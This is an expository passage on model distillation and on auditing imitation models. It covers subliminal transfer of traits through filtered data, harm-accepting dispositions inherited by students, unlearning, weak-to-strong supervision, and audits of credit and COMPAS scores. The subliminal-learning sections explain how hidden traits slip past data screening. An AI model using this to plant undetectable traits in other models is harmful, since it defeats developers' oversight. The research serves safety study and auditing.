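When a controller acts repeatedly, its errors can accumulate. Suppose each step adds an error of up to $w$, and the controller's corrections shrink the existing deviation to a fraction $r$ of its size. The total deviation then never exceeds

$$\frac{w}{1-r}.$$

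With new errors of up to 0.2 metres and $r = 0.8$, a margin of 1 metre is enough. If $r$ is 1 or more, the deviation can eventually exceed any fixed margin. This can happen with a cloned driver that never learned to steer back to the centre of its lane.

These calculations require a limit on the copy's worst error, which average agreement with the expert does not provide. The limit also has to hold after any later training, since fine-tuning can make a controller less cautious. Developers who are unsure of the worst error may choose a very large margin, but this can keep the system from completing its task. A car that waits for a gap wide enough for every conceivable error may never turn across a busy road, and Nguyen and colleagues' more cautious expert completed less of its long routes than the original did.

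## What passes from an older model to its student

The scores in ACAS Xu's tables served a single purpose, so the networks that copied them had little else to learn. A language model has many habits besides the skill a developer wants to copy, and any of them can affect its outputs. Its student may learn some of those habits along with the task, and may miss some of the good ones.

### Learning from text and from probabilities

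A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The simplest way to distil such a model is a form of behaviour cloning, in which the teacher demonstrates by writing answers and the student learns to predict them token by token.

The student can instead learn from all the teacher's probabilities, as in the earlier example of the wolf and the dog. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, do this in some of their experiments with Pythia-160M, a small research model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. In their version, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it. Training reduces

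$$\sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)},$$

averaged over positions, where $p_S(v)$ and $p_T(v)$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $v$. As in DAgger, the guidance covers situations that the student itself gets into.

Either method can pass on more than the ability to do the task. A physics problem may have one right answer, but its solution can be written in many ways. Even if a developer keeps only correct solutions, their wording and emphasis can vary with the teacher's other traits. Training on those solutions changes weights that the student also uses for other tasks.

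### Dispositions that pass through correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether answers to ordinary science questions could pass on a teacher's attitude to harm. They trained two variants of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on 22 short scenarios that each ended in a decision. One variant learned to accept a risk of harm and the other to avoid it. The two variants and the unaltered model served as teachers, and all three answered the same science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, then fine-tuned each student on the correct answers of a single teacher.

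The students were tested on ManagerBench, where a model must choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The table gives the share of cases in which each model avoided the harm.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student based on Qwen2.5-7B | Student based on Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Unaltered | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
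| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |

The two altered teachers differed by 31.4 percentage points. Their students differed by 27.7 points in one case and 23.5 in the other, although the students were built on different base models from the teachers and had seen no questions about harm. The students also generally improved on the science questions, as intended.

Students of the two teachers did not differ consistently in how often they complied with harmful requests, so the effect was narrower than a general loss of safety. The harm-avoiding students also became less willing to take practical action when only property was at risk, so part of what they acquired was plain caution. A third student, Ministral-8B, shifted in the same directions, but less. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with variants of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as teachers, the differences were smaller, and the Granite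 students hardly differed.

Much of the signal lay in "divergence tokens", positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. These made up about 2% of the text and included ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the Qwen student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for the Granite student, while leaving out the same number of random positions did not reliably reduce it. The gap also remained when another model paraphrased the answers. On-policy distillation, in which the students were not trained on any text by the teachers, still produced gaps of 7 and 9 points.

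Tang and Yen then tried to correct the harm-accepting teacher's students with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, and gave the unaltered teacher's students the same training. The gap between the two Granite students shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0 (65.5% against 72.5%), but the gap between the Qwen students shrank only from 14.6 to 12.8 (39.3% against 52.1%). The corrected Granite student was still much more harm-avoiding than the unaltered teacher's student had been before preference training, so a remaining gap does not necessarily mean that the corrected student is worse than the developer originally expected.

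### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The wording of science answers could carry some trace of an attitude, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that traits can also pass through sequences of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. The copy then also preferred owls. Code and written-out reasoning could carry traits too.

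Reading the data does not reliably reveal such a trait. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on examples that people and language models had screened for any link to Ronald Reagan. The share of answers in which the model named Reagan as its favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o had both failed to predict the change. The rise was smaller for pandas, from 13.4% to 30%, and data meant to favour New York City made the model name the city less often.

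Cloud and colleagues found that transfer worked mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights, and they offered a proof of why this should help. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, give a version for a single small training step, which has a simple core. Let $d$ be the change that the teacher's training made to the shared starting weights. Let $J$ be the matrix of how much each output on the unrelated inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J d$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

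$$d^\top\big(\eta J^\top J d\big) = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher acquired the trait in one small step, the student's step also moves the student closer to the trait, or at worst has no effect.

Suppose a teacher and student start with the same two weights, and each model's output is the sum of its weights. Acquiring the trait raises the teacher's first weight by 0.3 and its second by 0.1, so its output is 0.4 higher than the student's. Training the student to match that output, with a step size of 0.5, raises both of its weights by 0.2. This moves its first weight towards the teacher's, even though its training data contained no examples of the trait. A student with different starting weights might have an output that falls when its first weight rises. Closing the same gap of 0.4 would then lower that weight, moving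 it away from the teacher's.

The proof does not cover training over many steps, which is how real models are trained. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this case with networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that stood for nothing. The student started from the same weights as the teacher and learned only to match the three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

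In 78% of training steps, the student's update pointed slightly in a direction that improved digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, the student matched the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10%. So the small overlap described in the proof seems to have caused the transfer, at least in this simple setting.

A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher does not always inherit the teacher's trait, because the trait also has to affect the outputs that the student copies. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained networks to recognise both digits and clothes, then made a teacher by training a copy to confuse trousers with sandals. A student with the original weights was trained to match the teacher's digit outputs and no others. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost none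 of the confusion. In a small network of a simpler design, the student confused the two items about 41% as often as its teacher. In separate experiments with spare outputs, transfer also weakened once the teacher's weights had moved very far from the shared starting point.

### Does the student need the same starting weights?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a preference passes from teacher to student only if both have the same internal structures linking it to patterns in the numbers, and that separately initialised networks would not develop the same structures. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They compared students whose teachers favoured an animal with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The last column gives the median increase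 in the probability of naming the animal, among students that beat every control.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer without a shared start therefore occurred but was usually weak. A few students with neither in common gained far more, up to 61 points, though the strongest results often came after long training that also damaged the student's language. In OLMo, another family of models, the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and between 2 and 4 points for every other combination, so starting weights alone made little difference.

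Transfer between different models happened more easily with on-policy distillation, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this transfer can be explained by the teacher's probabilities, which included one for "bear" at every position even though the training text contained no animal names. The student learned from those probabilities. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it when Pythia-160M taught the larger Pythia-410M.

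Some of the signal in the number sequences may also lie simply in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers mostly destroyed the effect, so the signal may lie in different places in different models.

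According to Blank and colleagues, instructing a model to love cats shifts its internal activations in a consistent direction, and fine-tuning a student on that model's numbers produces a similar shift. They conclude that this transfer requires an adaptive optimiser, which scales the updates to each weight separately, but Tang and colleagues obtained transfer without one. It is also unclear whether these students acquire a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in such studies always favour the trait, so a student that names owls more often may have picked up only the concept of owls.

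### What students fail to inherit

Developers sometimes train a teacher model to ignore spurious cues, which predict the right answer in most of the training data but are otherwise unrelated to it. A bird classifier, for example, may rely on water in the background to recognise waterbirds. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) applied a range of methods for preventing reliance on such cues to language and image models, then distilled those models into smaller students. They measured the "spurious gap", or how much worse a model does on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer than on ordinary ones.

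The students generally had larger gaps than their teachers. They agreed with their teachers on ordinary examples but often disagreed on misleading ones. With the smallest students and no debiasing, switching to a larger, better teacher increased the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Students close to their teachers in size kept more of the debiasing. On the misleading examples, the students did about as well as models of the same size trained directly on the data with the same debiasing methods.

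This probably happens because, as with the brake light, the cue rarely conflicts with the right answer in ordinary training data, so a small student can match its teacher in almost every case by using the cue. Cheng and colleagues suggest better training examples, repeated rounds of distillation, or starting the student from the teacher's weights. The last remedy could have a drawback, since shared weights also make it easier for unwanted traits to pass to the student.

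Other behaviours change by different amounts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares models distilled from stronger reasoning models with similar models that had only learned to follow instructions. On neutral prompts, 10.5% of the distilled models' responses contained stereotypes, compared with 4.9% for the other models. Toxicity scores were much closer, at 20.3% and 17.7%. The distilled models were better at keeping personal information private. This comparison leaves out the teachers, so the extra stereotyping may have come from them or from the training itself.

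Overall performance can conceal differences between a student and its teacher. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, note that a student can predict text about as well as its teacher and still differ in truthfulness and ethical judgment. They suggest that distillation data contain few examples of either, and that a small student uses its limited capacity for more common patterns.

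### Leaving suppressed abilities behind

Incomplete inheritance can also be useful. Developers use "unlearning" methods to suppress a dangerous ability in a model, but a little fine-tuning often brings the ability back because the weights still contain it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distilling that model into a new one can leave the ability behind.

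Researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean standing in for a dangerous ability. They also trained an ideal teacher on English alone. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, to match the ideal teacher's outputs in both languages. Both students matched them almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned the students on Korean, the one that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other, which was about as slow as the ideal teacher. A close match to the teacher's outputs therefore did not show what a student still had in its weights.

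An ideal teacher is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues next applied three existing unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized student. These students also resisted relearning much better than their teachers. The result was the same for a model that had to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The benefit was smaller where the initial unlearning had worked poorly.

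Training from random weights takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, the researchers shrink the teacher's weights, add noise, and repair the damaged copy by distillation. More damage makes the ability harder to recover but requires more computation to repair. At the method's strongest setting, the ability was as hard to recover as in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80% as much computation as retraining.

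These results are compatible with *Imprinting*, in which a disposition passed from teacher to student despite different starting weights. The harm-accepting teacher's disposition affected the words it wrote, so its students could learn it. But a well-suppressed ability hardly affects the teacher's outputs, so a student that starts from scratch has almost nothing to learn it from.

### Using the teacher to find errors

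All these methods train the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, propose that the teacher should instead estimate the student's errors. This requires some examples with true labels:

1. The student makes predictions for the labelled examples, and developers calculate its errors.
2. They train the teacher to predict those errors from the inputs.
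3. The teacher estimates the student's errors on new, unlabelled examples.
4. Developers correct the student's predictions by these estimates, retrain it on the corrected values, and repeat.

Suppose the right prediction is 10, but the teacher's method always recovers only 80% of whatever it tries to learn. A student that copies the teacher learns 8, however much data it has. With the new method, the teacher estimates the student's error instead. A student that starts at 0 has an error of 10, which the teacher estimates as 8, so the student moves to 8. The remaining error is 2, which the teacher estimates as 1.6, so the student moves to 9.6. The next round takes it to 9.92. The teacher is as biased as before, but its bias applies to a smaller error each round.

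Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a general version of this. A teacher's bias distorts everything a student learns by copying it, but when the teacher estimates errors instead, its bias matters only for the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. For a broad class of statistical models, they show that the new method improves at the best possible rate as labelled data grow, while the copying student's error never falls below a fixed level. The method also helped in experiments with neural networks and image classification, which the theory does not fully cover.

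The method cannot correct every inherited flaw. If the teacher cannot detect some pattern at all, as in Hara and Hino's model, it will estimate the related errors as zero and the student will never correct them. The method also uses the labels as ground truth, so if they record past decisions, the student reproduces the decision-makers' prejudices more closely with each round.

### When the student is stronger than its teacher

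In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues studied the opposite arrangement, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), they fine-tuned a model at the level of GPT-4 on the predictions of one at the level of GPT-2. The strong model outperformed its supervisor and recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Researchers are still working out why it did not simply copy its supervisor's mistakes.

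A student model may avoid copying its teacher's errors because it cannot easily fit them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes theoretical work in which the student improves on its teacher when it cannot reproduce the teacher's errors, and the improvement grows with the disagreement between the two. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated solutions, can have this effect. It also shows that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and use its own earlier training for the hard parts. Other researchers stop training early, before the student has learned the errors. A strong student that trains for long enough without such limits may well learn them too.

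What a student inherits also depends on what the two models had already learned. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains that a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70% because each model has knowledge the other lacks. If the two models have the same gaps, the student has no independent knowledge to keep it from copying the supervisor's errors.

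A more accurate supervisor can be a worse teacher if its errors are easier for the student to learn. Suppose one supervisor mislabels 150 of 1,000 film reviews at random, and another mislabels only 100, all of them sarcastic reviews that it mistakes for praise. A student can average away the random mistakes, but it can easily learn to treat sarcasm as praise. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that, for students that can represent only certain patterns, the best choice of supervisors depends on which errors the student can pick up. Weighting supervisors by their own errors alone can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice. To choose well, a developer needs some correctly labelled examples as well as the supervisors' answers.

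## Auditing against outcomes

Developers who can wait for outcomes to be recorded can get those correct labels from them. Outcomes can also expose an inherited flaw, which shows up where the copy and the incumbent agree with each other but not with what happened. For example, a lender that trains a new model to imitate its old scorecard can compare the average default risk that each one estimated with the actual default rate.

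| Borrowers | Old scorecard | Copy | Actual default rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 20% | 20% | 10% | The copy inherited an error |
| Self-employed people | 10% | 20% | 10% | The copy introduced an error |
| Recent graduates | 20% | 10% | 10% | The copy corrected an error |

The lender has to compare groups, because a single default by someone with an estimated risk of 10% doesn't show whether the estimate was right. But tenants differ from other borrowers in age, income and much else, so a good audit has to separate the effect of renting from the effects of those other differences.

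### Comparing a model of the scores with a model of the outcomes

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) designed a way to audit a scoring model against outcomes without looking inside it or sending it new cases. Auditors need only a set of past cases with each case's score, its outcome and at least some of its features.

1. They calibrate the scores by plotting them against how often the outcome occurred. If the plot is not a straight line, they stretch or squeeze the scale until it is. The scale they use is log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the outcome.
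2. They train a "mimic model" to reproduce the calibrated scores from the features.
3. They train an "outcome model" of the same type, on the same cases and features, to predict what happened.
4. They subtract each feature's effect in the outcome model from its effect in the mimic model.
5. They retrain both models on many subsets of the data to see how much each difference varies, and use this to put a confidence interval around it.

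The first step matters because some scores have distorted scales. In Chicago, for example, the police score bore little relation to actual risk below 350 points, but risk rose sharply above that.

The subtraction is possible because both models are of the additive type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia:

$$g(\text{prediction}) = c + \sum_{k} f_k(x_k) + \sum_{k<m} f_{km}(x_k, x_m).$$

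Here $g$ converts a probability to log odds when the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The constant $c$ is the starting point. Each $f_k$ is the contribution of one feature, such as age, and auditors can plot this contribution as a curve. Each $f_{km}$ is the contribution of a pair of features. There is no obvious way to subtract one neural network or decision tree from another.

Suppose renting adds 0.6 to the log odds in the mimic model and 0.2 in the outcome model. The score then overstates tenants' log odds by 0.4, so a tenant with a true risk of 20% gets a score equivalent to about 27%. If $s$ and $o$ are the two estimated effects, the 95% interval for the difference is

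$$(s-o) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(o)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,o)}.$$

With variances of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.005, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Training both models on the same cases narrows the interval, because quirks of the sample tend to shift both estimates in the same direction and partly cancel out in the difference between them.

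Tan and colleagues audited one score at a time. An auditor could look for inherited flaws by applying their method separately to the incumbent's scores and the copy's, then finding features on which both differ from the outcome model in the same direction.

The audit includes race and gender in both the model that imitates the score and the model that predicts outcomes, even if the original score did not use them, because leaving them out spreads any bias across the features that correlate with them. A score can still be biased when its curve for race is flat. For example, it could penalise a mostly Black neighbourhood without having a separate race effect, and the auditor would have to notice that the neighbourhood's effect was larger than the outcomes justified.

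### Two known rules and two unknown ones

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings were at least partly known. Other researchers had proposed a rule for estimating whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave three points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, one if a secondary reason was the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the person's clothing. Tan and colleagues applied the rule to 126,457 stops from 2012, each with 40 features. The mimic model recovered all three weights exactly and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This was an easy test, because the rule was itself a simple sum.

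The Chicago score estimated a person's chance of being involved in a shooting, as either victim or offender. The police released data with 16 features and stated that the score used eight of them. The mimic model relied on those eight and gave no importance to the others, which included race and sex. The unused features gave the outcome model some useful information, so the police could have improved their predictions by including them.

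COMPAS is a commercial score that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker has not published its formula, but the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and outcomes from Broward County, Florida. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the effect of previous offences but differed on other features:

- The score rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes justified.
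- It overstated women's risk and understated men's.
- It treated 18- and 19-year-olds as low-risk, although the outcome model rated the youngest defendants as the riskiest.
- It also differed from the outcomes for people over 70.

These findings are less secure than the first two. The data covered fewer than 7,000 people, of whom 19% were women, 3% were aged 18 to 20 and 0.5% were over 70. The mimic model also reproduced COMPAS scores poorly, with a typical error of about two points on a ten-point scale, and more complicated models did no better. Some of the differences may therefore come from the mimic model rather than COMPAS.

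The last audit covered loans that Lending Club issued from 2007 to 2011. Having a mortgage increased the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than in later years. The company's scores showed this pattern much more weakly. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club was slow to update its model. But the outcome model learned from defaults that had not yet happened when the company scored the earliest loans, so even a lender that updated its model promptly could have had a similar gap.

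### Testing for missing features

An auditor may not have all the features that the original score used. Suppose a lender's score uses court judgments for debt, but the audit data leave them out. The mimic model will mispredict the scores of people with judgments. The outcome model will also tend to mispredict whether those people default, because judgments help to predict default. To detect missing features, Tan and colleagues therefore check whether the two models' errors are correlated.

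For COMPAS, the 95% interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, which suggests that ProPublica's data lacked something important. When the researchers added 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes, the mimic model barely improved, so a shortage of data was probably not the main problem. For the other three scores, the correlation was close to zero.

The test can detect a missing feature only if that feature both affects the score and predicts the outcome. If a loan officer marked people down for their accents, and accents had no connection with repayment, the mimic model would make errors that the outcome model did not share, so the test could miss the influence of this prejudice on the scores.

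### Loan officers who differ in leniency

Distill-and-Compare needs outcomes, and the Lending Club data include only loans that the company issued. Such data cannot show whether its refusals were mistaken, because of selective labels. Suppose another lender assigns applications at random to two loan officers, with these results:

| | Lenient officer | Strict officer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
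| Approved | 800 | 600 |
| Defaults among those approved | 100 | 72 |

Suppose also that 120 of the 200 people the lenient officer refused would have defaulted, although the lender cannot know this. The true default rate for all applicants is then 22%.

The lender can compare the strict officer with two models, one trained to imitate past decisions and the other trained on repayments, by using contraction, a method from *The Selective Labels Problem*. For each model, the lender starts with the lenient officer's 800 approvals and removes the 200 borrowers the model rates as riskiest. This leaves 600 loans with known outcomes, the same number that the strict officer approved. If 72 of the imitating model's 600 borrowers defaulted, that model chooses no better than the strict officer. If only 60 of the repayment model's borrowers defaulted, the imitating model has probably inherited avoidable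 mistakes, though the lender would need more loans to rule out chance.

Contraction assumes that both officers received similar applicants, which random assignment ensures on average. It also cannot test a model at an approval rate above the most lenient officer's, which is 80% here. The result applies only to the model working together with the lenient officer, who had already rejected 200 people, perhaps for reasons missing from the files. The model might have approved some of them on its own.

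*Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) adapts the method to a website where many small investors choose which loans to fund. It treats the investors active in each month as one decision-maker, which gives 19 "crowds" with different appetites for risk. Loan requests did not arrive at random, so the paper compares similar requests and checks whether crowds more willing to take risks saw riskier applicants. It finds no sign of this in the recorded features, but unrecorded differences between months could still affect the comparison.

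The paper also ranked the funded loans twice, once by a model's risk estimates and once by the extra interest investors had demanded. For the same amount invested, choosing the loans the model rated safest raised the annual return by up to 4.8 percentage points. This comparison needed no outcomes for unfunded loans.

Comparing the two officers' records also gives an estimate of how risky some of the strict officer's rejected applicants were. The lenient officer approved 200 more people and had 28 more defaults, which suggests a default rate of 14% among people whom only the lenient officer would approve. The rate among the strict officer's borrowers was 12%, so the strict officer was refusing people who were barely riskier than those borrowers, and a model trained to copy the strict officer would probably do the same.

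This calculation assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict officer would. If each would approve some people the other would refuse, the 14% does not describe any real group. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, consider the assumption particularly unlikely to hold when the comparison depends on random assignment to different decision-makers.

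An auditor might be tempted to apply the 14% to all applicants. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out when this is valid. Let $Z$ be the assigned officer, $A$ the decision (1 for approval), $Y$ the outcome (1 for default) and $X$ the recorded features. The general formula is

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(AY, Z \mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(A, Z \mid X)}.$$

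For two officers and all applicants together, the right side is the difference in defaults divided by the difference in approvals, or $0.028/0.2 = 0.14$. Chen and colleagues proved that the formula is correct if and only if the unrecorded facts that make officers disagree about a case are uncorrelated with its risk, a condition they consider too strong for many uses. In the example they are correlated, because both officers refuse the riskiest people, so the formula gives 14% when the true figure is 22%.

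Without it, the auditor can only calculate a range for the overall default rate. The rate is 10% if none of the 200 people the lenient officer refused would have defaulted, and 30% if all of them would have. The strict officer's records alone give a range of 7% to 47%. Random assignment means both ranges describe the same population, so the auditor can use the narrower one.

Rambachan and colleagues propose that the auditor assume a limit on how much the default rate of refused applicants can differ from that of approved applicants with the same features, then vary the limit to see when the conclusion changes. They applied this method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that assumed no difference suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how large the difference would have to be to eliminate this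 gap in accuracy, and left readers to judge whether that was plausible. Such judgments can be badly wrong. In the two-officer example, the refused applicants' default rate was 60%, which was 47.5 percentage points above the rate for the lenient officer's borrowers, and a cautious auditor might not allow for so large a difference.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar result for comparisons between algorithms and people. If the decision-maker saw information missing from the records, the data give only a range of answers. An exact answer requires that labels be missing at random and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

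Auditors cannot use differences in leniency to learn about cases that everybody refuses. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial, so no judge would have records of how such defendants behave when released. For the child-maltreatment hotline, they compared a model of the call workers' decisions with a model of outcomes, much as in Distill-and-Compare. If the outcome model gives a high risk to reports that workers would confidently dismiss, either the model or the workers must be wrong. In the real data, the two models largely agreed on those reports. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the outcome model was trained on the reports that workers chose to investigate and had to extrapolate to the rest.

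### Outcome tests and the margin

An outcome test compares the outcomes of approved people from different groups. The economist Gary Becker proposed it to detect discrimination. If approved applicants from one group repay more often, the lender may be demanding more of that group. The same difference in repayment rates causes bias reversal, in which a model favours the group that an officer treated more harshly.

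But repayment rates can differ even if the lender treats everyone alike. Suppose the lenient officer's 1,000 applicants belong to two groups, and the officer approves anyone with a default risk of 20% or less:

| Risk of default | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 100 | Approve |
| 20% | 150 | 250 | Approve |
| 60% | 50 | 150 | Refuse |

The officer held both groups to the same standard, since the riskiest people approved in each had a 20% risk of default. But group A had more very safe applicants, so 45 of its 450 approved applicants (10%) defaulted, compared with 55 of 350 (16%) in group B. An outcome test would therefore suggest that the officer held group A to a stricter standard. A stricter standard changes the cut-off, but the test compares average default rates, which also include people who were nowhere near the cut-off. This problem is called inframarginality.

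In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that outcome tests can mislead in practice. Their alternative jointly estimates each group's cut-off and the distribution of risk within each group. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the results of this method depend heavily on the assumed shape of that distribution.

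One proposal is to combine the outcome test with a comparison of approval rates. Under this test, a lender discriminated against a group if the group got fewer approvals and its approved members repaid more often. In the example, approved members of group A repaid more often, but the officer approved 90% of group A and 70% of group B, so the test correctly finds no evidence of discrimination.

Gaebler and Goel proved that a positive result is reliable if one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily as risk increases. In the example, group A's share falls from 75% to 38% to 25%. The condition can fail when risk is easier to judge in one group. In one of their cases, a lender applies the same cut-off to everyone, yet one group has both a lower approval rate (38% against 50%) and a higher repayment rate (67% against 62%), so the test wrongly indicates discrimination. The condition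 held approximately in the data they examined on lending, law schools, bail and policing. When they applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

Auditors can also try to measure outcomes at the margin directly. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that borrowers who barely qualified for credit had default rates 1 to 6 percentage points above their group's average. The marginal rates did not differ detectably between groups, so this test found no evidence that the lenders were prejudiced.

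### Profit as an outcome

Loan prices allow another kind of outcome test. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on one-year loans and loses everything when a borrower defaults. It should charge 13.7% interest to someone with a 5% risk and 27.1% to someone with a 15% risk, and will then earn 8% on average from both. Average returns should therefore be equal across groups even if their risks differ. If the second borrower's risk is really 18%, the lender earns only 4.2% on average, so a low return suggests that it underestimated the risk.

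Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, applied this test to 79,251 loans that an American online platform made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform had apparently charged Black borrowers and men less than their risk justified.

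The researchers checked two other explanations. A lender that dislikes risk may accept lower profits on safer loans, but Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and the platform had set some of its highest profit targets for them. Those borrowers might also have been better at shopping around, but similar gaps remained when the researchers estimated profits as if all approved applicants had accepted the loans they first requested.

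The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same features, without race or gender. The substitute underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's own prices had the same pattern, since at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. An auditor could compare default rates at each interest rate without access to the model or its features.

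Adding race and gender corrected both errors but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a developer who checked nothing else would hardly have noticed the problem. The change would be illegal under American lending law. Coots and colleagues estimate that it would lower Black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points and raise women's by 1.5. A new model trained to copy the platform's prices would probably inherit both errors.

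The audit assumes that the lender prices loans according to risk. It also covers prices but not refusals, so if the platform had refused some Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly, profits would still have been equal. The researchers had to infer race and gender from names and locations, which may have made the gaps look smaller than they were.

### Approving some refused applicants at random

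Random approval tests refusals more directly. Suppose the lender in the earlier example picks 20 of the lenient officer's 200 refused applicants by lottery and gives them loans, and 12 of them default. Each of the 20 represents ten refused applicants, so the lender estimates that 120 of the 200 would have defaulted and that the default rate for all applicants is 22%. With only 20 loans, the 95% interval for the overall rate is roughly 18 to 26%, still much narrower than the range of 10 to 30% consistent with the officers' records.

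Approving some refused applicants by lottery works regardless of why officers refuse people or how the officers differ from each other, and it includes applicants whom every officer would refuse. But officers must not veto loans approved by the lottery, even in the most worrying cases, and the borrowers must accept the loans, on terms like those the lender would normally offer. Applicants can have different chances in the lottery. A lender could approve one in ten of most refused applicants and one in 50 of the riskiest, as long as it records these chances and counts each borrower in the first group as ten people and each in the second as 50.

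The 1,967 loans that Monedo granted at random are enough to estimate the overall bad rate to within about 2 percentage points, but for a group with 200 of those loans the margin of error would be about 7 points. Few lenders have such data. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, most studies of methods for handling refused applicants have tested them on accepted applicants instead.

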